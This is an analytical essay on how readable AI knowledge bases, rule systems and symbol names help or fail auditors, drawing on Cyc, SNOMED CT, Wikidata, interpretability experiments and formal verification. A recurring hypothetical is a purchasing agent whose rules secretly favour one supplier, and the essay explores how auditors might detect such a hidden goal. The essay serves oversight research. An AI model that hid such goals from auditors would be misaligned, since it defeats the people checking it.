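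CycL can express what the reasoning program is trying to do at any moment and why, much as MYCIN could show the goal behind a question. Lenat and Marcus set a higher standard for a trustworthy AI, whose current ethical principles should be "explicitly known and inspectable by everyone it is affecting". They say this should be one of the few rules that never change, but they don't describe how Cyc meets it.

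Few outsiders could check whether Cyc stayed understandable. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside Cycorp lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, admires it as a "magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project and the harshest of these assessments, Liu puts its cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Liu's account of Lenat's original prediction that Cyc, once it knew enough, would learn by reading and running its own experiments.

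Liu mainly complains that Cyc never became intelligent, which is a separate question from whether people could read it. But Cyc's secrecy counts against it on both, because if only the company's staff can read a knowledge base, the public has to take the company's word for what is in it. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) note in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that researchers in the field still aim to build a comprehensive resource like Cyc.

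A 2021 LessWrong post, *Let's buy out Cyc for use in AGI interpretability systems*, proposed paying Cycorp to publish Cyc so that researchers could match the parts of a neural network to Cyc's concepts. English words are ambiguous, but Cyc would have a separate symbol for, say, "friend" in the Quaker sense. Researchers could also test a match by checking whether the network agreed with Cyc's assertions about that concept. Commenters were sceptical. One guessed at a price of $25 million and thought existing language models could supply most of the same knowledge. A note added in January 2026 calls the post "terribly outdated" and links to a revised proposal to use any large, open, readable model of the world, including one made by machine learning. The revision gives perhaps a 50% chance that even a superb model would go unused or be only marginally better than a mediocre one. Both versions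 would use readable knowledge to interpret another system, which is not expected to be readable by itself.

### Marks for answers and marks for explanations

Cycorp's explanations did go before independent judges once, in the pilot of Project Halo. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, gave three teams four months to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. It then set their systems 100 unseen questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The teams translated the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that they hadn't slipped in any help. Three chemists marked each answer for correctness and, separately, for the quality of its explanation in English. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, report the scores:

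| Team | Answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SRI International, with Boeing and the University of Texas | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

SRI's answers earned the equivalent of a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, enough for credit at some leading universities. This was a good result for four months' work.

Explanations scored lower than answers partly because the chemists rarely gave marks for explaining a wrong answer. Dividing each team's explanation score by its answer score roughly corrects for this. The ratio was about 73% for SRI and Ontoprise and about 65% for Cycorp.

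Cycorp's explanations were no less accurate, and the chemists seldom found mistakes in the English that Cyc composed automatically from the steps of its proof. But some explanations ran to more than 16 pages, with the important chemistry buried in arithmetic. SRI's engineers instead wrote the English by hand. For each rule that needed explaining, they supplied a sentence to print before it, another to print after it, and a list of supporting facts to explain in between.

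The chemists preferred SRI's explanations, although these came with a weaker guarantee of reflecting the system's reasoning. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that the supporting facts in an explanation needn't be the ones the system used to reach its answer. The engineers also had to make sure that the English matched the formal rule, because nothing in the software did so. MYCIN had avoided such mismatches by building its English from the same blocks as its rules.

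An engineer could attach the sentence "This supplier has the lowest total price" to the purchasing agent's rule that picks B. If someone later changed the rule but forgot to update the sentence, the agent would keep printing it, even if nobody intended to deceive.

Faithful explanations can still be readable. The UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* attributes some of the lost marks to the format of the test, which gave the chemists no way to ask for more detail. A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY once and stop. A sixteen-page explanation is much less of a burden when the reader can open one step at a time.

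The pilot also showed that even readable statements need to be checked by people who know the subject. SRI's knowledge engineers, who weren't chemists, wrote a statement implying that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons). Barker and colleagues remark that chemists know this to be clearly false. The statement was short and easy to read, but it was still in the knowledge base at the time of the exam. *Project Halo Update* describes the project's next system, AURA, which was meant to let physicists, chemists and biologists enter the knowledge themselves.

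Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the others, but the team couldn't demonstrate any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge.

### How a foot gets into the pelvis

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for medical records, with codes for hundreds of thousands of diagnoses, procedures, body parts and other medical concepts. Health-care providers in more than fifty countries use it (*Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*, 2018). It is organized mainly by "is a" links, which record, for example, that viral pneumonia is a pneumonia and that pneumonia is a lung disease. Researchers rely on these links to find patients (*Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, 2024). Someone who searches for lung disease expects the results to include everyone with viral pneumonia.

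Editors enter some of the links and definitions, and a program called a classifier works out the rest. A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that editors working at different times enter the following:

1. A foot structure is a lower-limb structure.
2. A lower-limb structure is a pelvic-girdle structure.
3. A pelvic-girdle structure is a pelvic structure.

The first and third look fine. The second is wrong but easy to miss, because the leg attaches to the pelvic girdle and most anatomy courses teach the two together. The classifier applies "is a" literally, so it infers that a foot is a pelvic structure. If a pelvic disorder is then sensibly defined as any disorder located in a pelvic structure, a search for patients with pelvic disorders will return people with sprained feet.

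The second line confuses being a kind of something with being connected to it. In *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, Héja, Surján and Varga (2008) found real errors of a similar type when they compared SNOMED CT's structure with a formal scheme of the most general categories of things. The most important were mistakes in the hierarchy and "is a" links mixed up with other relations, mostly "part of". The paper concluded that these errors impede formal reasoning. In terms of the four conditions, the links were readable but poorly grounded.

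Nobody can find such errors by reading everything, so auditors look for signs of trouble. They may compare concepts that have similar names but different definitions, or group suspicious-looking concepts together. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* (2016) points out that such groups help with quality control but don't easily reveal where an error came from. The paper instead catalogued the 852 patterns in which editors had combined relations when defining concepts. Two of the 19 hierarchies, clinical findings and procedures, accounted for 92% of these patterns. Earlier research had found more defects in the parts of an ontology that don't follow an explicit pattern.

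Logic offers a more direct way to trace a bad conclusion to its origin. Many ontologies use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which lets software compute a *justification* for anything the ontology implies. A justification is a set of statements that together imply the conclusion but no longer do if any one is removed. The justification for "a foot is a pelvic structure" consists of the three numbered statements, so an editor can read those instead of searching through hundreds of thousands.

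Repairing the fault still takes knowledge of anatomy. Deleting the first statement would stop the foot from being classified under the pelvis, but also under the leg. The right repair is to replace the second "is a" with a relation that means "is attached to", run the classifier again and check that no other classifications have changed. If the same conclusion has a second justification, the foot will remain under the pelvis until someone breaks that one too.

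Even a short justification can be hard to follow. Suppose the purchasing agent uses an ontology with these three statements:

1. A supplier is preferred if every complaint against it is minor.
2. Every preferred supplier is local.
3. Any supplier with a complaint on file is local.

The three statements imply that every supplier is local. A supplier with a complaint on file is local by the third statement. If a supplier has no complaints, then logically all its complaints are minor, because it has none that isn't. That makes it preferred, and therefore local. Software derives this immediately, but a person may read the statements several times and still miss it. An ontology can therefore become too hard for a person to follow at three statements, long before its size is a problem.

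Some problems with SNOMED CT come from how people use its codes rather than from its logic. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* (2022) recommends its hierarchies to researchers as an explainable way to define groups of patients, but warns that these may not match the groups the researchers intend. Someone studying diabetes may or may not want to include diabetes during pregnancy. Doctors may also have recorded a cancer under a code intended for laboratory reports on tissue, where a researcher wouldn't look for it. Checking the definitions would not reveal this mismatch.

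### Ten million contradictions in Wikidata

Specialists maintain Cyc and SNOMED CT, but anyone can edit Wikidata, a free knowledge graph and sister project of Wikipedia. It had passed 120 million entities by 2025, according to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025). Each entity has a page of statements, such as "father: Christopher Douglas Adams" on the page for Douglas Adams. Two kinds of link classify the entities. "Instance of" connects an individual to a class (Douglas Adams is an instance of human), and "subclass of" connects a class to a broader one (human is a subclass of person).

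Neither link has a formal definition, and Wikidata doesn't compute what its statements imply. Unlike PROSE's developers, Wikidata's editors can introduce a contradiction without seeing a warning. Individuals should be at the bottom of the hierarchy, with classes of individuals such as "human" one level up, classes of those classes above them, and so on. In June 2024, Patel-Schneider and Doğan found 120 items that were instances of themselves (*Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, 2024). Only seven of these, such as "entity", were correct. The other 113 included several people. If a person is an instance of himself, he counts as a class, and "human" is no longer a class of individuals. These 113 mistakes disrupted the levels of 1,171 classes.

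They also found 6,379 classes that couldn't have a fixed level, because two routes down to the same item put it at different levels. This is expected of a few very general classes, but not of "human" or "ship". Such faults have multiplied over the years. Patel-Schneider and Doğan cite a count from early 2016 of 15,177 cases in which a class was both an instance and a subclass of the same class. A follow-up more than five years later found over two million.

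The first repairs had mixed results. Wikidata probably has no legitimate use for classes above the third level, yet 1,413 appeared to be on the sixth level or higher. Breaking the 113 loops and fixing some related errors reduced that number to 722. Another repair removed a link that had put more than 3,000 classes of chemicals on both the second and third levels, but the number of classes with that conflict rose from 3,159 to 3,446. Other people were editing in the meantime, but the main reason was that many of the same classes had a second contradiction, through protein families, which kept them in conflict.

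A companion study, *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024), looked for things that belong to two classes that Wikidata declares to have no members in common, such as abstract entities and concrete objects. It found 86,042 classes and 9,951,333 individual items in violation, counting an item once for each pair of classes it violated.

The situation is less serious than it sounds, because when a class is in violation, so is every class below it. Doğan and Patel-Schneider looked for the topmost classes in violation and found 14,480, of which 10,753 had to do with genes. Editors had used "gene" both for a sequence of letters, which is abstract, and for a stretch of molecule, which is physical. They had put "gene" itself only under abstract entities, so it was not in violation, but thousands of its subclasses were also under concrete objects. Removing "gene" from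 the abstract entities would fix most of the 14,480.

The contradiction appeared in the entries for those subclasses, but its cause was in the entry for "gene", so a reader who opened only one entry would not have seen both. Other violations came from rules that were wrong. For example, Wikidata divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft with no overlap, but a seaplane is both a watercraft and an aircraft.

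Wikidata's explicit format did make it possible to count all this. Patel-Schneider and Doğan could write down the pattern of a mistake and use a fast query engine to find every instance in the graph, in some cases within 15 seconds. Someone still has to think of the pattern first, and a false statement that contradicts nothing else in the graph won't match any pattern.

Single facts also remained as easy to check and correct as in a much smaller system. Anyone can look up who Douglas Adams's father was, see whether the statement has a source, and change it if it's wrong. Statements with much wider effects can be corrected the same way. The class "biological sequence" was causing around 50,000 violations because, like "gene", it was classified as both abstract and physical. Doğan and Patel-Schneider looked up how a published biomedical ontology treated the concept, found it under "data", removed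 the link to physical structures, and cited the ontology so that other editors would be less likely to object.

An auditor would have the same advantage if the purchasing agent got its supplier information from a knowledge graph. B's delivery charge would be a statement on B's page, and the auditor could add it if it was missing. But the auditor would have to suspect the delivery charge before looking for it, and the statement that favoured B might be several levels up, on a page that doesn't mention B. The graph would also contain only facts about suppliers, and other code would determine how the agent used them, just as other code determined PROSE's preference for cheap configurations.

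## Do readers catch more faults in a model they can read?

The evidence so far comes mostly from people who built, repaired or studied one system at a time. They rarely had a comparison group, so it is hard to say how much the readable format helped them. An experiment can provide that comparison by giving some people a readable model and others the same model with its workings hidden.

Whether reading a model helps may depend on the reader's task. An auditor who reads the purchasing agent's rules might try to predict which supplier will get the next order, spot a mistake in a past order, or work out whether the rules serve an undisclosed purpose, such as enriching supplier B. The auditor could predict every order correctly without suspecting the favouritism.

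### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of each apartment's features. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another used eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the model's prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

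In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would answer, saw its answer, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-feature model's weights guessed its answers much better than everyone else, with an average error about 0.9 standard deviations smaller (calculated from the test statistics). But they didn't follow the model's advice any more closely than people given an eight-feature model whose weights were hidden, although copying the model's answers would have made their estimates more accurate.

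The last two apartments were chosen so that the model would price them badly. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model doesn't compare bathrooms with bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for two bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The table gives the size of that gap in each experiment, again calculated from the test statistics.

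| Experiment | Participants | Change from the first experiment | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | 0.2 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | none |
| 4, no warning | about 400 | People no longer guessed the model's answer | 0.4 |
| 4, with warning | about 400 | The same, plus a red notice that the apartment was unusual | none |

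The effects are small to moderate, but in the opposite direction from what most people would expect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. The gap disappeared when the warning drew attention back to the apartment, which fits this explanation. The visible eight-feature model showed the most numbers and was the hardest to predict in the first two experiments, which also fits, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

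I would not conclude from this that an auditor is better off with a hidden model, because an auditor's job is more like the researchers' than the participants'. The participants were laypeople pricing one apartment after another, and nobody had asked them to look for a weakness in the model. The researchers did look for one when they designed the traps. They read the weights, saw that the model overvalued bathrooms, and so knew which apartments would fool it. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box.

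### Rules for feeding aliens

A weighted sum isn't a set of rules. Narayanan and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, studied what makes rules slow to read, and many of the same researchers returned to the question a year later. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and gave them short sets of rules about what imaginary aliens like to eat or which medicines suit them. Nobody has prior knowledge of aliens, so participants had to rely on the rules. A typical one ran:

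`calm or nodding and sunny → spices or vegetables and grains`

Participants had to answer a set of practice questions correctly for their results to count, and only 367 of the 900 were included in the analysis. Many of the others were apparently rushing to get paid.

For each question, participants predicted what the rules would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a recommendation. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts in them and how often conditions recurred.

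Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept once on its own line and then used its name than when the rules spelled out the conditions each time. This surprised the researchers, because breaking a long rule into named parts is supposed to make it easier. The result may not apply to people who use the same names every day, as MYCIN's developers did with "compromised host", because the concepts in the experiment were new to the participants.

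None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy first and speed second. The form of the question did have an effect. In the experiments on length, the odds of a right answer were roughly a fifth as high for what-if questions as for predictions. This is a problem for auditors because Ward and colleagues' test for intention is itself a what-if question: would the agent still pay B's higher price if B profited either way?

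The longest rule set also had only ten lines, while XCON had 6,200 rules. Most lines didn't depend on other lines, except when a rule mentioned a named concept. Readers then had to work out whether the concept applied before they could use the rule. Named concepts slowed readers more than any other feature, and expert systems routinely chain rules together in the same way.

How the same knowledge is laid out also affects how well people can use it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared formats on a credit-scoring task. People were more accurate with decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid, and preferred them to the other formats. But Lage and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people preferred trees to tables for games. They also cite one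 in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from independent rules than from an ordered list, where a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. XCON's maintainers faced a similar difficulty, because they had to work out which rules would run before which.

More detailed explanations can help or harm users. In one study that Lage and colleagues review, people understood a recommendation system more accurately when its explanations were more complete. In another, very detailed explanations from a clinical advice system made users trust it more but also rely on it too much.

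### What nobody asked the participants

These experiments tested prediction thoroughly but error-spotting more narrowly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured whether people noticed a bad answer, and Lage and colleagues measured whether people could tell when an answer didn't follow from the rules. Neither group planted a faulty rule and asked people to find it.

Neither study asked participants what a model was for. In the apartment experiments, participants knew from the start that the model was meant to estimate prices, which is why a wildly high estimate for a one-bedroom apartment counted as a mistake. An auditor looking for a hidden goal can't assume they know the model's purpose. Checking its answers against its rules doesn't help much, because if the rules favour supplier B, every order to B will follow from them.

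Researchers could test this directly by copying a set of a few hundred purchasing rules, planting a preference for one supplier in half of the copies, and giving some auditors the rules and others only the order book. They would then count how often each group finds the preference and how often each reports one that isn't there. Researchers have run auditing games of roughly this kind on neural networks. Until someone does this with rules, reading experiments can't give much support to the claim that readable knowledge reveals goals, though they don't refute it either.

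### Readers with more patience

If human readers miss faults mainly because their attention is limited, an AI reader might catch more. Most of the evidence comes from program code, which, like a rule base, consists of separate statements with exact meanings that a trained person can read.

VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, found more than 500 serious security flaws in open-source code. Decades of expert review and millions of hours of fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails) had missed them. The experts could read the code too, so readability alone wasn't enough, and finding the flaws took a reader that could get through far more code.

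A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, searched 281 open-source projects and listed 23,019 possible flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by late May 2026 and confirmed 1,726, or 91%. Nobody outside Anthropic had looked at the other 21,119, which the company attributed to a shortage of reviewers. Repairs also lagged, with Anthropic's public tally (2026) listing 5,087 disclosed flaws in early November, 629 of them known to be patched.

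So with AI readers, the bottleneck is now judging and fixing faults rather than finding them. The 91% is impressive, but it is the share of reported flaws that are real, and an auditor who receives a clean report needs to know how many flaws the model misses. Finding decades-old flaws is also weak evidence of how well a model reviews code written by other models, which may share its blind spots.

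A security flaw is also easy to define, because almost no program should let a stranger take it over. Logic bugs are closer to the problem of hidden goals. A program with a logic bug breaks the unwritten rules about how it ought to work, usually without crashing or doing anything else that automated tools can detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that the simplest of four tested methods for finding such bugs with language models worked best. To recognise a logic bug, the reader has to infer what the developers meant the software to do. Developers normally want readers to understand that purpose, and the names and comments in their code help to show it. Someone who wanted the purchasing agent to favour B would write misleading comments or leave them out.

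### What 180 million lines of proof cover

A mathematical proof can show that code is correct without relying on a reviewer to notice faults. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) writes that he would much rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It wouldn't matter if the model wrote nonsense, because a small, trusted program checks every proof and rejects invalid ones.

Proofs of this kind used to take experts years, which ruled them out for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, so each already had tests that fed it generated inputs. The work went roughly like this:

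1. The researchers took an existing fuzz test and turned its expected result into a formal statement: for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
2. Claude wrote a proof of that statement for the compiled program, meaning the low-level instructions that the processor runs.
3. Rocq, a proof checker, verified each step.

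EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs covered 239 fuzz tests and took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs' total length at 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, as the Russian technology site OpenNET noted in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

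The proofs were possible because every compiled instruction has an exact meaning, so a machine could work out the consequences. Nobody has to read the 180 million lines. In terms of the four conditions, the code was tractable for this question, though the compiled instructions are barely readable.

People still have to read the statement at the top. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof holds only for its own specification and model of the world, and that choosing these well is now the hard part. The no-crash proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on an idealised processor with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover faults caused by several threads running at once or by hardware malfunctions. A library could also be proved crash-free and still return the wrong answer every time.

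OpenNET reports a more ambitious specification from the same project, for which Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a proof that it followed the behaviour of the standard interpreter. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed 99.95% of the time and differed on around 850 programs. The differences were known edge cases, but it took testing to find them, because a proof can't show that its own specification is slightly wrong.

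An auditor who suspected the purchasing agent of favouritism could try to write a formal test for its absence. For example, the test could require that if suppliers A and B kept their names but swapped quotes and delivery records, the agent's orders would swap too. A rule with a hidden bonus for B would fail this test, but so would a harmless rule that settles ties alphabetically. The three rules about past deliveries, urgent orders and low stock would pass, because they favour whichever supplier wins the early orders.

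The auditor would also have had to suspect favouritism between suppliers. A proof about A and B doesn't help if the agent's undisclosed goal is to place orders just before the end of the quarter so that a manager earns a bonus. Proving a limit on what the agent does, whatever its reasons, can be more useful. For example, limiting every supplier to 40% of the year's spending caps the cost of any favouritism, including kinds nobody has thought of.

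## Do the names of symbols show what the symbols mean?

If someone consistently replaced the words "supplier", "total price" and "urgent" in the purchasing agent's rules with arbitrary symbols, a reader would understand very little of the rules. The agent would still place the same orders, because the software only checks whether one symbol matches another.

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who built R1) criticized AI researchers for giving their programs and data structures names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. His paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, called these names "wishful mnemonics". In the main passage, which Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott objected that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and "may mislead a lot of people,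 most prominently himself". McDermott wanted the researcher to call the loop G0034 instead, and see whether he could still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding. According to Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself, and spent three pages on the misuse of "is a" links.

One of those links recorded that happiness is a state of mind:

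`IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)`

McDermott suggested renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, which turns `IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)` into the much less impressive `IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)`. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* replaces the other names too, and says that deleted names "don't grow back". The result is `G1071(G1072, G1073)`, and nobody could tell whether it was about happiness or hamburgers.

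### The argument in steps

In 2022, John Wentworth used the renaming test to compare symbolic systems with neural networks, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Together with McDermott's criticism, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A symbolic program handles symbols by their form. It can tell whether two symbols are the same, but not what either means in English.
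2. Replacing every name consistently with a random string therefore leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.
3. A name can therefore be wrong without anything going wrong, and a program that works well may still have misleading names.
4. To find out what a symbol stands for, people have to ignore its name and study how the program uses it and what sets its value.
5. People who study a neuron in a neural network have to do the same thing, so symbolic systems are no more interpretable than neural networks.

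The rules of a symbol system manipulate symbols purely by their shape, according to the definition in Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols that the learner can't read. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that a learner who already knows enough of the words can get the rest from definitions, but has to learn those first words some other way. Harnad proposed connecting the basic symbols to learned detectors that pick out, say, horses from sensory input. He thought neural networks were a natural way to build these detectors, though a detector can also learn to respond to the wrong thing.

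An auditor has an easier problem than Harnad's. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad was asking how symbols could be meaningful in themselves, whether or not anyone interprets them. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) compares rival versions of that question. For the auditor, "total price" doesn't have to mean anything to the purchasing agent. The auditor only needs to know whether the figure under that name matches what the supplier will charge, and a person can check that.

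### Renaming a sprinkler and a purchasing rule

Wentworth's example is a small causal model in the style of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics behind such models. In the model, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, which makes it slippery.

To illustrate the model with made-up numbers, suppose that in summer the sprinkler is on 50% of the time and it rains 10% of the time, independently, and that the pavement is wet whenever either happens. The pavement is dry 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9) and wet 55% of the time. Someone who finds it wet should put the chance of rain at 0.10 ÷ 0.55, or about 18%. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance of rain falls back to 10%, because the sprinkler already explains the water.

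This seems like common sense about pavements, but the calculation never uses the names. The last column below adapts a second example of Wentworth's, about sleep, which has the same arrows:

| New name | The pavement | A night's sleep |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | season | season |
| G2 | sprinkler on | hot bedroom |
| G3 | rain | no exercise that day |
| G4 | wet pavement | bad night's sleep |
| G5 | slippery pavement | unproductive next day |

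Finding that G4 is true raises the chance of G3 to 18%, and learning that G2 is true brings it back to 10%. The arrows rule out some readings, such as G3 being an effect of G4, but they don't show whether the model is about pavements or sleep.

Wentworth thinks that someone with this renamed model is in the same position as someone who suspects that a neuron detects trees. A "tree" label doesn't help either of them check whether the symbol or neuron reliably responds to trees. He suggests we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their parts don't come with names that make people think they already understand them.

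The same test on the purchasing agent gives a more encouraging result. Suppose its main rule is:

`IF x is approved AND x has the lowest total-price THEN order from x`

After renaming, it becomes:

`IF x is G12 AND x has the lowest G31 THEN G7 x`

An auditor who wants to know what G31 is has to find the line that calculates it:

`G31 of x = G40 of x + G41 of x`

G40 comes from the goods line of a supplier's quote, and G41 from the delivery line. Supplier B leaves the delivery line blank and bills for delivery later, so its G41 is always zero. The auditor has now found the missing delivery charge. Someone with the original rule could have traced the figure in the same way, but they would have had no reason to because it was called "total price".

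The sprinkler model is a drawing with no rain gauge attached, but the purchasing agent's G31 depends on quotes from real firms, so the auditor learned more about what its symbols mean. The auditor still has to compare the figure with B's invoices, which are not in the rule base.

Renaming also helps with anything labelled as a goal. If the agent's memory contains `GOAL: lowest-price`, the auditor can rename GOAL to G50 and search for the code that reads G50. If no code reads G50, deleting the entry would change no orders, so the entry isn't a goal in the sense of something the agent chooses its actions to achieve.

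### How much can a reader work out without names?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed Wentworth's post and agreed with its main point but thought the title was too strong. A probabilistic program may well need far fewer unlabelled parameters than a neural network to solve the same problem. The program is obviously easier to interpret if it needs 5 parameters and the network needs 5,000, but nobody can interpret either if the program needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion. Byrnes would have preferred a title to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

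Wentworth is right about the title. Deciphering five symbols may be the same kind of problem as deciphering billions, but an auditor could decipher five in an afternoon. His conclusion fits systems as large as today's neural networks much better than it fits MYCIN.

Other commenters defended structure. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that it limits what a system can compute, and so leaves less to inspect. If researchers found that a neural network was carrying out a standard method of inference on a huge Bayesian network, that would be great progress even if they couldn't interpret the nodes. Anyone who builds the Bayesian network directly knows from the start that the system works this way.

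Structure can also narrow down what the symbols mean. People who work on program synthesis, in which software writes programs to fit data, pointed out that designers usually restrict the software to building blocks that people understand. If a program for drawing handwritten characters can only combine pen strokes, an unnamed part of it must have something to do with strokes. Byrnes accepted this for handwriting but doubted that it would hold for a model of the whole world, including fashion and mathematical technique, which might be a billion times more complicated.

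Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) provide some evidence on how much a reader can recover from structure alone. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, they gave AI systems 360 planning tasks of eight types. Each task described some objects, the available actions and a goal, and the system had to find a sequence of actions that reached the goal. They then replaced every name with a random string. Changing the names doesn't affect a classical planner, which searches through the possible actions, but it does affect a language model, which has learned what words usually mean. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks with the original names and 152 with the random ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell less, from 245 to 231.

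Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the eight puzzle types from their structure alone. One was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. So a model can sometimes recover the missing names, although these puzzles were probably in Gemini's training data. Harnad similarly explains that people can decipher ancient languages because they already know another language and a good deal about the world.

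Gemini never recognised the other four types of task, yet it solved 134 of those tasks without names and 141 with names. It could work out how to reach a goal without identifying what the task was about. Similarly, an auditor reading renamed rules could follow every step without being able to tell whether G12 means "approved" or "owned by the manager's cousin".

### How often people choose misleading names

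The best argument for trusting names is that the person who wrote the code usually chose them. One commenter asked Wentworth whether human engineers ground the symbols by deciding what each one stands for and how to set it from the inputs. A programmer who names a variable "rain" and connects it to a rain gauge probably has rain in mind. If the name is wrong, someone may notice that the program malfunctions and fix it. Wentworth replied that variables in large programs do drift from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are cases of this. He agreed that the problem is much worse in a system of the same size whose structure no person wrote.

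Some bad names don't cause bugs, though. MYCIN's developers used "significance" for a second idea as well, and the program kept giving correct answers. The purchasing agent wouldn't crash because of B's delivery charge either.

Good names help readers. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, 88 Java developers looked for faults in short pieces of code. They found mistakes in what the code did about 14% faster when it had descriptive names. The names made no such difference to finding syntax errors, which doesn't require understanding the code.

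Names in real code are less reliable. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson took six short procedures from widely used Java libraries, removed the procedures' own names, and asked nine professional developers to work out what each one did. For each procedure, some developers saw the original variable names, while others started with a, b, c and so on and got the original names in stages. In three of the six procedures, the original names made no significant difference to how long the developers took. That result alone would be weak evidence with only nine people, but the researchers also found that some of the names were poor or misleading. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes these names as worse than consecutive letters of the alphabet, and adds that the original programmers presumably didn't intend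 to mislead anyone.

One of the procedures swaps the items at two positions in a list, moves both positions inwards, and repeats until they meet. A careful reader can see that this reverses part of the list, even if every variable is a single letter. They can also see that the list holds true-or-false values, because the code declares this. But they can't tell from the code whether those values record which suppliers are approved or which patients have a fever.

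People also choose different words for the same thing. Avidan and Feitelson cite an earlier study in which two people favoured the same term for an object less than 20% of the time. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) found that the names of variables and functions vary widely. It also cites research in which experienced developers preferred to rely on variable names rather than comments, so a bad name can mislead even a developer who distrusts comments.

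### When a person didn't choose the name

A symbol's name is evidence of what its author thought the symbol stood for, or wanted it to stand for, when they named it. This evidence is often good, especially if the author also wrote the code that sets the symbol's value and nobody has changed that code since, but it is poor if the author wants to hide something.

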